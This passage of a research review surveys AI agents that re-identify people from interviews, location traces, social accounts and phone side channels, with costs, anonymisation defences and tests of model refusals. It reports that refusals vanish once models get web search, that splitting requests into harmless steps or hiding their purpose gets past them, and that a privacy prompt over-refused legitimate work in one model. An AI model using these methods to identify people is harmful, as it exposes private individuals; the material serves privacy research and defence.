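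TOP-Bench has no attacker. As in the InferLink tests with customer tables, the agent draws a conclusion nobody requested. A manager could exploit this tendency by asking employees' assistants for unusually detailed reports, but the study didn't test that. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy.

### Side channels

A system can also leak a secret through a side channel, which is a by-product of its work such as timing, size or power use. If a website takes slightly longer to reject a wrong password when the username exists, anyone who times its responses can find out who has an account.

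In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for side channels on iPhones. An iPhone app can't see what other apps are doing, but it can check how much storage is free or time how long a small graphics task takes. Both measurements change when another app opens, because apps write temporary files and compete for the same chips. In 93.1% of tests, free storage alone was enough to identify which of 100 popular apps was open.

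Their system, SCAgent, has three stages.

1. Find sensitive actions. An agent taps through an app as a user would, and a language model judges which actions reveal something private, such as turning on pregnancy tracking.
2. Find leaks. A model reads technical documentation and suggests measurements that might change during those actions. A verification step rejects any that contradict the documentation, that an ordinary background app couldn't make, or that don't identify the action at least twice as well as guessing.
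3. Test the leaks. A program learns from labelled recordings of the measurements and then tries to identify the action behind each new recording.

The model suggested 80 measurements, and 39 passed the researchers' checks. Of the 41 rejected, 30 revealed too little about what the user was doing, and the iPhone's restrictions prevented a background app from taking ten others.

| What the attacker wants to know | Best earlier method | SCAgent | SCAgent without previously known leaks |
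|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 100 apps is open | 94.1% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Which of 100 websites the user visits | 93.7% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Which of six actions the user takes in Flo, a health app | – | 97.1% | 94.3% |

The last column suggests that blocking the known leaks wouldn't be enough. The main tests used older versions of Apple's software, but on the recent iOS 26.4.2, SCAgent still identified 96.5% of website visits and 82.0% of apps. The app figure is less certain because it comes from one test recording per app.

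All of these tests are easier than spying on a real user, because each recording came from a known list of apps, websites or actions. Real people also visit thousands of other websites, and a program that always picks one of its 100 websites would mislabel all of those visits. Precision would fall, just as it falls when most forum accounts have no match in the attacker's pool.

Adding noise to the measurements reduced the accuracy for websites to about 30%, compared with 1% for guessing. However, the noise could disrupt apps that need accurate readings. Updating the measurements less often had little effect. The researchers reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026.

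### Human effort and access

SCAgent automated much, but not all, of the expert work. The agent explored Android versions of the apps because agents that can operate iPhones were less developed. People then matched each action to its iPhone equivalent. They also installed the apps, set up accounts, wrote instructions describing what an attacker could do, and chose 18 sensitive actions for closer study. For the test on the recent software, they recorded 500 app launches by hand.

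Using the model to find an app's sensitive actions cost $1.98 and took 57 minutes. Using it for all eight rounds of suggesting and checking measurements cost less than $2. These figures exclude the recordings. The main tests needed 50 recordings for each app and website, or 10,000 in total.

The attack works only if the attacker's app is running on the victim's phone. In the researchers' scenario, the app poses as an audio player and asks for no permission that requires the user's consent. The researchers submitted such an app to Apple's App Store, where it passed review, but never released it. They removed Apple's restrictions from their test phones to make recording easier, but a real attacker wouldn't need to.

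This attack requires more than ordinary access. Any app is allowed to take the measurements, but the victim installs this one, and Apple's reviewers approve it, believing that it only plays music. An attacker with only a search engine, a browser and a code interpreter couldn't carry out the attack. The agent also finishes its work before the spying begins, since a fixed program interprets the recordings. The study therefore shows that agents can reduce the expertise needed to discover leaks, not that an agent can spy on a phone from outside. A company whose genuine music player is already on millions of phones would come closer to ordinary access. It could take the same measurements without tricking anyone into installing the app, although its users wouldn't have agreed to the monitoring.

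## How agents compare with human investigators in cost, time and queries

The search for leaks on iPhones cost only a few dollars in model fees, not counting the time people spent installing apps and making recordings. Researchers usually report what an agent costs but seldom measure how long a person would need for the same job. For example, *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) includes no controlled test with a human analyst.

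In the table below, a dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Case | Tools | Query cap | Cost and time per target | Precision | Recall | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings, two known (GPT-5) | Files, code | – | – | – | 79% | None |
| Redacted interviews (GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort) | Web search | 10 searches, 15 results each | 41–258 seconds across the five best configurations | 94% of confident names | 48%, several guesses allowed | None |
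| Hacker News accounts | Web search | – | $1–4, minutes | 90% | 67% | "Hours", not measured |
| Location traces | Web search, web pages, files | – | $2.24, 17 minutes | 95% | 42% | None |
| Photographs (GeoTrace, Gemini 3 Flash) | Web search | About one search used | $0.18 | – | 26% within 1 km | None on the same pictures |
| Dossiers on academics (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Web search, images | – | Under $3, 21 minutes | 93% of facts | – | Students found 15 facts in 18 minutes, the agent 96 in 21 |
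| Questions about volunteers | Web, paid databases | – | $16 | – | 55% of questions | Detectives: 55% for $284 |
| Company databases (agent plans the questions) | Database queries | – | – | – | 4–40% of attempts | None |

Success means something different in each row, so the rows don't rank the attacks by danger. Only the two dossier tests timed people on the same task as the agent.

### What a correct name costs

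An attacker pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the useful figure is

cost per correct name = total cost / correct names = cost per attempt / recall.

This comes to $5.35 for the location traces and about $1.50 to $6 for Hacker News.

The next table scales both results up to 10,000 targets. The last column shows the results if only a tenth of the phones belong to people whom public sources can identify, and if the agent's success and error rates within each group match those in the Swiss test.

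| | Hacker News accounts | Location traces | Location traces, a tenth identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $10,000–40,000 | $22,400 | $22,400 |
| Correct names | 6,700 | 4,200 | 720 |
| Wrong names | 740 | 230 | 500 |
| Cost per correct name | $1.50–6 | $5.35 | $31 |

The last column is closer to what the buyer of a broker's dataset would face. The attacker pays about the same fees but gets far fewer correct names. Stopping early would save the attacker little, since even the shortest attempt in the Swiss test took almost 12 minutes.

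Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait without changing the fees. At 17 minutes each, 10,000 attempts would take 118 days one after another, about a month with four running at once (as in the study), and a little over a day with 100 running at once.

### Who the humans were

The best-known comparison predates the agents. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) reported that language models could infer personal traits at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times as fast. They gave GPT-4 and other models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight traits, such as age, income and location. The models had no tools and did not name the people behind the profiles.

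The researchers did the human work themselves, spending about 112 hours on the profiles. Unlike the models, they could see which communities each comment came from. They could also use ordinary search engines for the hardest traits, but not language models. At $20 an hour, their work would have cost about $2,250. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

The researchers' answers also served as the answer key, so GPT-4's accuracy of 85.5% is how often it agreed with them, and the test couldn't have shown it doing better than they did. The researchers also had more to do, because they rated how certain and how difficult each answer was. GPT-4 averaged about three seconds per profile, which suggests that the program handled several profiles at once. A team of people could have divided the work too, so the 240-fold figure probably overstates the difference in speed on a single profile.

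Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* for AutoProfiler, a system that builds profiles from Twitter accounts. One agent plans, a second collects posts, a third extracts personal details and a fourth resolves contradictions. With GPT-4, the system took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 per user. The researchers again acted as the human profilers, to avoid showing people's data to outsiders. They put their own time at around an hour per user and priced it at $30 an hour, which makes AutoProfiler 120 times as fast at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

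That hour included clicking, taking notes and searching online. AutoProfiler had no web search, so the people had a broader task. Du and colleagues also give no accuracy figure for the human profiles, so the comparison doesn't show what either side achieved in the time it took.

Both cost ratios depend on the assumed wage. At the $72 an hour that the private detectives charged, GPT-4 would have cost about 1/400 as much as the researchers in the Reddit test, and AutoProfiler about 1/120 as much as those in the Twitter test. The agent that matched real detectives cost 1/18 as much as they did. The difference was smaller because the agent had to search for its answers, which cost $16 per investigation instead of cents, and because the detectives could use AI services themselves. The 1/18 figure comes from only seven volunteers, but it is the better guide to the cost of an investigation because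 the agent and the detectives had to answer the same questions.

The comparison with doctoral students gives a similar cost ratio. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chen and colleagues' agent found about 89 correct facts per person for under $3, or at most 3.4 cents each. If the students had earned $30 an hour, their facts would have cost about 59 cents each, roughly 18 times as much. This ratio depends on the assumed wage, so its close match with the detective test is partly luck.

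Later papers have used the older ratios to support claims about agents. Thees and colleagues base their discussion of cost and speed on the Reddit measurements and their own informal observation. Lermen and colleagues write that their agent does in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, but they didn't time an investigator. Both claims are plausible, since a person would have to read the same pages, but neither study provides a human figure to compare with the agent's.

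### How far ten searches go

*AgentDoxx* sets the clearest query limit. It allows an agent ten searches per interview, with up to 15 results from each, or 150 results at most. At one minute per result, a person would need two and a half hours to review that many.

Ten searches are enough to follow a few good leads but not to check a long list of candidates. In Ruth Calder's case, three searches might find the licence register, the alumni newsletter and the radio club, leaving seven for checking candidates. That would be enough for a shortlist of five people, but with 25 the agent would need another clue or a page covering several of them at once.

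Wen and Li tested two models at a low and a high reasoning setting under the same cap. In the table, a round is one reply from the model, either a batch of searches or the final answer. Models process text as word fragments called tokens, and the token count covers everything the model read.

| Model and effort | Rounds | Tokens read | Right name appeared in results | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
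| GPT-5 Mini, minimal | 2.0 | 8,500 | 26.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high | 6.7 | 146,800 | 43.1% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 2.5 | 15,800 | 42.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest | 3.2 | 60,700 | 53.3% | 48.1% |

Higher effort settings helped both models, but with steeply diminishing returns. At its lowest setting, GPT-5.6 Terra read about 41,000 tokens for every correct name. At the highest setting, each additional correct name took about 490,000 tokens, 12 times as many. The difference in cost is smaller, because agents reread much of the same text in each round and providers usually charge less for repeated text.

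Switching models improved accuracy more than searching longer did. GPT-5 Mini at high effort was about as accurate as GPT-5.6 Terra with no reasoning, but it read nine times as much text and took 127 seconds rather than 13. Among the five best configurations, Kimi K3 averaged three rounds and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost six, but accuracy differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

These results don't isolate the effect of the search cap, because a higher reasoning setting changes how a model reasons as well as how much it searches. A cleaner test would give the same model 5, 10, 20 and 40 searches and change nothing else. The detective study comes closest. Making the agent's budget about four times as large raised its score from 55% to 78%, but the study varied how much money the agent could spend rather than how many searches it could run.

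Extra computing can improve matching without additional searches. When Lermen and colleagues matched film fans across Reddit communities, a higher reasoning setting raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99% precision. The candidates came from a fixed pool, so the model could only compare them more carefully.

Du and colleagues measured the value of dividing the work among several agents. They hid names, places and numbers in the tweets of the 100 most-followed people on Twitter, had agents build a profile of each person from those tweets, and asked GPT-4 to name the person from the profile. The agent that extracted personal details cost $0.23 per user when used alone, and its profiles led to the right name 72% of the time. The full team of four agents cost $0.59 per user and reached 92%, so each additional correct name cost about $1.80, compared with $0.32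 for each of the first 72. These rates wouldn't apply to ordinary people, because GPT-4 already knew a lot about these celebrities and the researchers told it to expect a public figure.

None of this shows whether agents search more efficiently than people, because the human comparisons measure work in minutes, hours and dollars, not searches. They would not distinguish a detective who makes 20 well-chosen searches in four hours from one who makes 200 careless searches in the same time.

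### Running searches in parallel

An agent can save time by sending several searches at once, but it has to write them all before seeing any results. Agents that sent all their searches in one batch therefore couldn't search for more about a name they found.

An attacker can get around a cap by repeating the whole investigation, because each new run starts with a fresh allowance. The cap in *AgentDoxx* was the researchers' choice, not a limit enforced by the data holder like a database's privacy budget, so an attacker can also raise it by paying for more searches.

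An attacker can limit the number of extra runs by repeating only the promising cases. When Wen and Li did this with the 1,250 real interviews, the repeats added at most 348 runs, or 28%. Counting first runs and repeats, they needed about 38 runs for each of the 42 interviews that passed their repeated-run test.

Repeating an attack can't identify people who have left too little trace. If two attackers each identified 48% of the synthetic interviews and their failures were unrelated, together they would identify 73%. The researchers tested many more than two configurations, but all of them combined identified only 506 of the 822 interviews, or 62%. The configurations mostly failed on the same interviews, so an attacker would gain less from more runs than if the failures were unrelated.

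The total number of searches matters most to the websites that receive them. If each of 10,000 targets took ten searches, an attacker would make 100,000 searches, or about 3,300 a day over a month. Running 100 agents at once would produce about one search a second, which a small directory site could easily notice and block.

### Where agents and people have the advantage

Much of what the agents did was ordinary desk research that a human investigator would also do, such as looking up addresses, opening staff pages and comparing dates. The agents have an advantage because they read quickly and don't get tired or bored.

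Agents have a greater advantage over human investigators where the work requires calculation. The Swiss location agent found each home by sorting the phone's positions into grid cells of about 111 by 76 metres and picking the cell with the most positions, then repeating this inside that cell with smaller cells of about 11 by 8 metres. An analyst with mapping software could do the same, but would need to know the method. In the film-rating test, the agents compared noisy records with 1,000 rating histories, which would be tedious to do by eye.

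Agents can also try guesses that rarely succeed. The dossier agent in the study by Paleka and colleagues tried many possible web addresses and checked the time zones in records of code changes. The tournament that ranked matches between Reddit accounts used about 37,500 comparisons, which would take a person 104 hours at ten seconds each.

People and software can also share the work. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifiable and searched LinkedIn by hand, using traits that AutoProfiler had inferred. This left one to five LinkedIn profiles per user. With traits from a commercial tool for detecting personal data, the same kind of search left 340 to 620. A person can look through five profiles in a few minutes, so AutoProfiler made the manual search practical. But the researchers didn't know the users' real names, so they couldn't confirm a match even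 when only one profile was left.

Human investigators still have an advantage when the evidence isn't online. They can telephone a former colleague, or visit an apartment building and read the names beside the doorbells. One call or visit might have settled either of the two Swiss cases in which the agent found the right name but couldn't confirm it. Local knowledge also helps, since a neighbour may already know who works nights at the hospital.

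Being able to phone people may not remain an advantage of human investigators. The researchers deliberately limited the Swiss agent to reading public information, but they consider it technically feasible for an agent to contact people by email or phone. The detectives weren't allowed to interview witnesses either, so none of these tests shows how much such conversations help.

It is harder to say whether agents or human investigators are better at spotting false matches. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of the 11 scientists their agent had named because of contradictions the agent had missed or discounted. But nobody has confirmed the other nine, so the review doesn't show how accurate the human judges were.

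An attacker could pay for such a review. If a person spent ten minutes on each name at $30 an hour, checking the roughly 4,400 names in the 10,000-phone example with the Swiss success rate would cost about $22,000. That would double the attacker's bill to catch some 230 mistakes. If only a tenth of the phones belonged to identifiable people, checking the roughly 1,200 names would cost $6,100, and 500 of them would be wrong.

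## Changing text before release: masking, rewriting and false details

Once a text is public, its publisher can't stop others from searching for the person behind it, so publishers try to remove identifying clues before release. The usual method is entity masking, in which software replaces names, places, organisations and similar items with placeholders. It leaves the other words unchanged, even though they often contain the combination of quasi-identifiers an agent needs to identify the person.

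### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose the invented soil scientist from the earlier interview example says the following. The table shows three ways of changing her answer.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm Marta Quill, a soil scientist at Norrvik University. I measure how road salt changes the fungi beside motorways. My first method failed, so I borrowed one from brewing research, and last spring we released a reference collection. I let an AI model draft my code, but I check the statistics myself. |
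| Masked | I'm NAME, a soil scientist at ORGANISATION. I measure how road salt changes the fungi beside motorways. My first method failed, so I borrowed one from brewing research, and last spring we released a reference collection. I let an AI model draft my code, but I check the statistics myself. |
| Generalised | I'm an environmental scientist at a university. I study how pollution affects living things. My first method failed, so I adapted one from another field, and we later published some of our materials. I let an AI model draft my code, but I check the statistics myself. |
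| Details replaced | I'm a soil scientist at a university. I measure how farm lime changes the mosses beside railways. My first method failed, so I borrowed one from papermaking research, and last spring we released an online atlas. I let an AI model draft my code, but I check the statistics myself. |

Masking hides the name and the university, but an agent can still find the same few papers from the road salt, the fungi and the reference collection.

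The generalised version could describe thousands of people. It keeps what Quill said about AI, but researchers couldn't use it to compare how soil scientists and chemists use AI.

The third version reads as naturally as the original and leads an agent to the wrong project. However, it is false, and it may point to a real team that studies mosses. If Quill mentions road salt again later in the interview, the contradiction may reveal the change.

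*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much identifying information remains in a text after masking. A language model wrote texts about 100 people, using details from American census records along with invented names and contact details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if an attacking model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the country matched them.

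Microsoft's masking tool Presidio reduced the share of re-identified people from 100% to 41% when the texts stated identifying details plainly, from 98% to 77% when the details were written in unusual ways, and from 32% to 30% when the context merely implied them.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

Newer methods use a language model's guesses to decide what to change. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced adversarial anonymisation, which works in a loop.

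1. Guess. One model reads the text and infers the writer's traits, such as age, job and location, giving its reasons.
2. Edit. A second model receives the guesses and reasons, and removes or generalises the words behind them.
3. Repeat. The first model attacks the new version. The loop ends when it can no longer infer any of the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In one example, a writer recalls walking over to see "this left shark thing" after final exams. The comment names no place, so a masking tool has nothing to remove. But a model can infer that the writer lived in Glendale, where the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show made the "left shark" famous. The editing model then uses the reasoning behind that inference to decide which words to change.

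*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) steers the attacker towards a false answer. The user or the program picks a false value, for example an age of 55 for someone who is 35. A model then guesses the writer's age. If the guess is right, a model rewrites the text to hint at the false age, perhaps by mentioning a grown-up daughter. The guessing and rewriting stop as soon as the guess is wrong, to avoid unnecessary changes.

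*Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) describes RUPTA, which also measures how useful the text remains.

1. A privacy evaluator lists its K best guesses at the protected information. If the right answer is on the list, its position is the privacy score, and the evaluator explains which clues gave it away. Otherwise the text gets the maximum score, K + 1.
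2. A usefulness evaluator rates how well the text still supports a chosen task, such as classifying people by occupation.
3. An optimiser edits the text to raise the privacy score. Once that score reaches its maximum, the optimiser tries to improve usefulness without lowering it.

If P is the privacy score and U is usefulness, the optimiser prefers version a to version b when

P(a) > P(b), or P(a) = P(b) and U(a) > U(b).

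With K = 5, a text that scores 6 for privacy and 40 for usefulness therefore beats one that scores 5 and 95.

The table shows the attacker that each method faced in its main test and how often that attacker was right.

| Method | Attacker's task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial anonymisation, five rounds | GPT-4 infers eight traits from 426 Reddit profiles | 86.7% | 41.6% |
| IncogniText | Phi-3-small, a small model, infers eight traits from 525 synthetic conversations | 71.2% | 7.2% |
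| RUPTA | A language model re-identifies celebrities from biographies | 100% | 52.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods by comparing rows. The first two attackers inferred traits rather than names, and none of the attackers could search the web. Knowing someone's city narrows the candidates far more than knowing their country. After three rounds of adversarial anonymisation, GPT-4 still got 46.1% of countries right but only 1.3% of cities.

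The 7.2% for IncogniText is probably too optimistic, because Phi-3-small seems to have served as both the guesser inside the loop and the final attacker. When other models did the rewriting, the attacker was right 13.5% to 15.4% of the time. That is still much lower than the 43.2% that Frikha and colleagues measured for adversarial anonymisation on the same conversations.

Adversarial anonymisation also depends on knowing which details to look for. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the full list of 15 kinds of detail in their test, re-identification based on plainly stated details fell to 2%. When they gave it only five of the 15, chosen at random, the rate was 44%. A standard list of traits would include Quill's age and occupation but not her work on road salt and fungi.

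### Masked and falsified interviews against web search

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li tested masking and false details on 143 of their synthetic interviews. They used 12 model configurations, 11 of which could search the web. To create false details, a model checked each interview against a list of known facts about the person and replaced each one that appeared with a plausible false value of the same type.

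| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

After masking, at least one configuration still named the right person in 85.3% of the sampled interviews. This rate doesn't apply to interviews in general, because the sample included only interviews that at least one configuration had identified before masking. Wen and Li grouped these interviews by how many of the 12 configurations had originally named the right person, from one to twelve, and drew at random from each group.

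The sample also seems easier than the identifiable interviews as a whole. Before any changes, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting named the right person in 95.1% of the sample. Across all 822 interviews, it did so in about 395, which is at most 78% of the 506 that any configuration identified. If the 85.3% applied to all 506, about 53% of the 822 would remain exposed after masking, but this is probably an overestimate.

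However, 85.3% may be too low for the sample itself. It is the same as Kimi K3's score, which would mean that the other 11 configurations named nobody Kimi K3 missed. That would be surprising, because with false details the best configuration named 56.6% and all 12 together named 69%.

The researchers had already taken out people's names, so masking had little left to remove. The test therefore shows what a masking tool adds to an interview that someone has already redacted, and is weaker evidence of its effect on raw text.

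False details more than halved mean accuracy and stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. The false details failed on other interviews partly because the edits missed some passages about the same fact. Several reasoning models also detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors, and kept the candidate who matched the remaining details. To avoid these failures, a publisher would have to make the false details consistent throughout the interview. Even then, an agent that doesn't find the right person may name a stranger, which Wen and Li regard as shifting the harm to someone else.

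### Finding risky passages from recorded attacks

An agent's searches show which details it found useful. If it searches for road salt and fungi together and finds the right paper, those words need redacting even though neither is a name. Wen and Li used this idea to train a model that marks risky passages.

1. Label. GPT-5.4-mini reads an interview, the known facts about the person, the attackers' searches and results, and the written reasoning of three open-weight models. It marks the exact passages that carry identifying combinations.
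2. Train. A small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-7B, learns from these labels to mark such passages. The training data consists of identifiable interviews outside the test sample.
3. Redact. The publisher removes or paraphrases the passages that the small model marks.

Before training, the small model marked 8.2% of the text, and 20% of what it marked matched GPT-5.4-mini's selection. After training, it marked 2.7%, and 77% of that matched. But it marked only 52% of the text that GPT-5.4-mini had marked, up from 40% before training.

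Redacting the marked passages reduced mean accuracy to 35.1%, about as much as false details did, without adding anything untrue. The best attacker still named 55.9%. The redaction also changed about six times as many characters as masking did, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better passages. Redacting the same amount of text at random would have been a useful control.

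The paraphrasing results allow a fairer comparison. Paraphrasing only the marked passages left mean accuracy at 48.4% and changed 0.91% of characters, while masking and paraphrasing left it at 45.9% and changed 1.50%. The new method therefore protected slightly less but changed less text. It may do worse on other kinds of interview, because the training and test interviews came from the same generator and used the same eight questions.

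### What researchers lose

Li and colleagues measured both protection and usefulness on the 53 real Anthropic interviews they had selected as identifiable. They checked whether a language model could still recover facts about the participant, such as their field, and facts about how the participant used AI. They also counted pairs with one fact of each kind, because research questions often combine the two. In Quill's interview, one such pair is that she is a soil scientist and that she checks the statistics herself.

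Their own method, AURA, first uses a web-searching agent to find the clues specific to each interview. AURA adds these to the usual list of traits and uses adversarial anonymisation to locate the risky passages. A model then writes several replacements for those passages alone, and AURA keeps the version that reveals least, breaking ties by usefulness.

In the table, the number of people named is a range across three web-searching attackers. The techniques in the last two rows replace words at random under differential privacy, the method that adds noise to database answers.

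| Method | Named, out of 53 | Facts about the person kept | Facts about AI use kept | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 26–40 | 97.9% | 97.7% | 95.6% |
| One brief request to a model | 11–18 | 88.8% | 97.7% | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 10–12 | 67.4% | 95.9% | 66.3% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2–7 | 75.0% | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Random word changes, ε = 100 | 3–13 | 74.1% | 72.4% | 55.2% |
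| Random word changes, ε = 30 | 0–2 | 22.1% | 47.1% | 14.1% |

Rewriting preserved almost everything participants said about using AI but lost much of the information about who they were. This loss therefore matters little for a study of common complaints about AI but a lot for a comparison between professions.

Random word changes at ε = 30 protected people best, but in practice the protection came from ruining the text. The formal guarantee is very weak at that setting because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about ten trillion for each word.

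The evidence that AURA works better than adversarial anonymisation comes from only a few interviews. The strongest attacker named seven people after AURA and 12 after adversarial anonymisation, a difference that could be chance. Rewriting can also introduce errors. Human raters found false information in about 13% of AURA's passages and in eight of the 16 passages from the brief request.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a program could still classify the writers of Reddit comments by occupation after the comments were rewritten by one of three methods. Its accuracy fell from 58.5% to 35.7% with RUPTA, 21.3% with adversarial anonymisation and 13.5% with IncogniText. The attacker's success was similar in all three cases, at 35% to 38%. RUPTA kept more of the useful detail because it knew the task in advance. That advantage may not help someone who reuses an interview years later for a question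 nobody planned for.

### Restricted access and no release

Rewriting creates its own privacy risk, because a model has to read the original. A publisher who uses a commercial model sends the unprotected interview to another company. *GRASP* (2026) describes how to train one small model to guess, rewrite and check the result locally. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, which a publisher can run on its own machines, performed nearly as well as GPT-4. AURA's first step is harder to keep private, because its agent sends clues from the original interview to a search engine.

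For a few short, complex interviews, manual editing can be more accurate than software, according to *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026). Some researchers withhold even edited transcripts. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a study of software security, many interviewees held senior posts and came from a small pool, so the researchers judged the risk of re-identification too high. They instead published their interview questions and a codebook, which defines the themes they looked for and gives example quotes. Other researchers can examine or repeat the study's design, but they can't check how the team interpreted each full interview.

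Restricted access is a compromise. Wen and Li are designing a hosted service through which other researchers could run supervised tests on their unreleased interviews. For interviews conducted by AI, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) recommends keeping transcripts on infrastructure that the researchers control. It also recommends that consent forms explain what data the researchers store, whether people or outside companies will see it, and in which jurisdiction.

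Li and colleagues advise publishers to test a release against several attacking models and to tell participants about the remaining risk. Such tests cover only models that exist at the time. If a better attacker appears later, an archive can tighten access to its transcripts, but a publisher can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

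## Limits set by model developers, platforms and the law

Rewriting protects only unpublished text. For everything already public, people depend on limits that others set. Developers can train models to refuse, websites can restrict automated visitors, and lawmakers can forbid some uses of personal data.

### Refusals and web search

Chen and colleagues measured how often commercial models declined to profile the 30 computer scientists from their dossier test. "Deep research" is a product mode in which a model searches at length and writes a report.

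| Model | Refused without web search | Refused with web search | Refused in deep research mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | – |

Except in Gemini's deep research mode, the refusals disappeared once the models had search and could do harm. Without search, at most 7% of the facts any model offered were correct. With search, GPT-4o offered about eight facts per person, and 71% of them were correct. Some of the refusals without search may have had little to do with privacy, because a model may also decline when it has no information about the person. The study counted every declined request as a refusal, without separating the two reasons.

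Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that refusals depend on the product as well as the model. The model refused all 30 requests in deep research mode and none with ordinary search. When the researchers used it in their own agent, IcebergExplorer, it refused for one of the 30 people. These samples are small, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Zero refusals in 30 requests is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 12%.

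*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, reports that Claude and ChatGPT's deep research mode often refused to compile a profile of a named person, while the researchers' own program compiled detailed profiles of consenting members of their team. The paper gives no refusal rates, so it is evidence that this difference exists but doesn't show how large it is.

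### Instructions to protect privacy

A company that offers an AI agent can give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which apply to every user's request. Ko and colleagues tested one in InferLink, their benchmark of paired customer tables. The prompt instructed the agent not to link records through shared details, to refuse to identify individuals, and to offer group statistics instead.

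| Model and request | Linked the person, before | After | Completed the task, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5, harmless analysis | 77% | 7% | 97% | 92% |
| Claude 4.5, find a particular customer | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |
| GPT-5, harmless analysis | 13% | 0% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-5, find a particular customer | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |
| o4-mini, harmless analysis | 40% | 5% | 82% | 75% |
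| o4-mini, find a particular customer | 72% | 20% | 77% | 60% |

The instructions worked best when the user hadn't asked the model to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 almost stopped linking people during harmless analysis and still completed 92% of the work. When the user asked it to identify a particular customer, its usefulness fell by more than half. Ko and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, meaning the model also refused legitimate parts of the task. This loss isn't inevitable, since GPT-5 linked almost nobody and completed nearly as many tasks as before.

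The prompt fitted the test unusually well because it described the situation the agent would face, with one file that identified people and another that didn't. An agent that reads an interview and then searches the web gets no such clear warning about which facts it mustn't combine.

*AgentDoxx* tested that harder case. Wen and Li put a short instruction in the system prompt not to identify anyone, then asked 12 model configurations to name the people behind 143 synthetic interviews. The table shows results for six configurations and the average across all 12.

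| Configuration | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it | Right name in the search results, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 95.1% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal effort | 61.5% | 58.0% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |
| Average of all 12 | 75.1% | 21.6% | 44% |

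The instruction lowered the average more than any tested change to the text. It stopped two of the strongest configurations from naming anyone but had almost no effect on some weaker ones. An attacker who could choose among the 12 configurations would still have named 58% of the interviewees by using GPT-5 Mini.

The agents also found more than their answers show. The agent withheld the name in 989 of the 1,716 attempts, but in 37% of those its searches had already returned it. One agent made eight searches, two of them with the person's real name, and received eight pages that named the person, then gave an empty answer. Someone who runs their own agent can usually read its search results, so an empty answer does little to keep the name from them.

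In 58% of the cases where the agent withheld the name, it still described the person in detail. One such answer described the person's post and named both of their institutions, which would be enough to identify them with an ordinary web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always gave such a description, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting usually returned nothing.

The instruction changed what the agents looked for, and the right name appeared in the search results in 43.8% of attempts, down from 76.6%. But a system prompt protects people only if whoever runs the agent wants it to. It suits a company that gives its staff a data assistant, or a developer that runs a public chatbot. An attacker who builds an agent can leave the instruction out of the system prompt.

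### Why harmless steps are hard to refuse

To find Ruth Calder, the fictional electrician, an agent might list the radio clubs in a city, summarise a college newsletter and check when someone got a licence. People make all of these requests for ordinary reasons. Together they invade her privacy, but a model can't detect this if it receives each request separately.

Chen and colleagues added an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks at four stages of IcebergExplorer's work: scoring search results, extracting passages, updating the profile and drawing conclusions. Three of the four models they tested never refused. The fourth, GPT-4o, blocked 6.9% of the requests to draw conclusions and none of the others. That figure may be too high, because the researchers also counted badly formatted answers as successful defences.

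Hiding the purpose of a request can have a similar effect. In Wen and Li's review of the real Anthropic interviews, a version of the attack that never mentioned identification produced 27 of the 43 matches.

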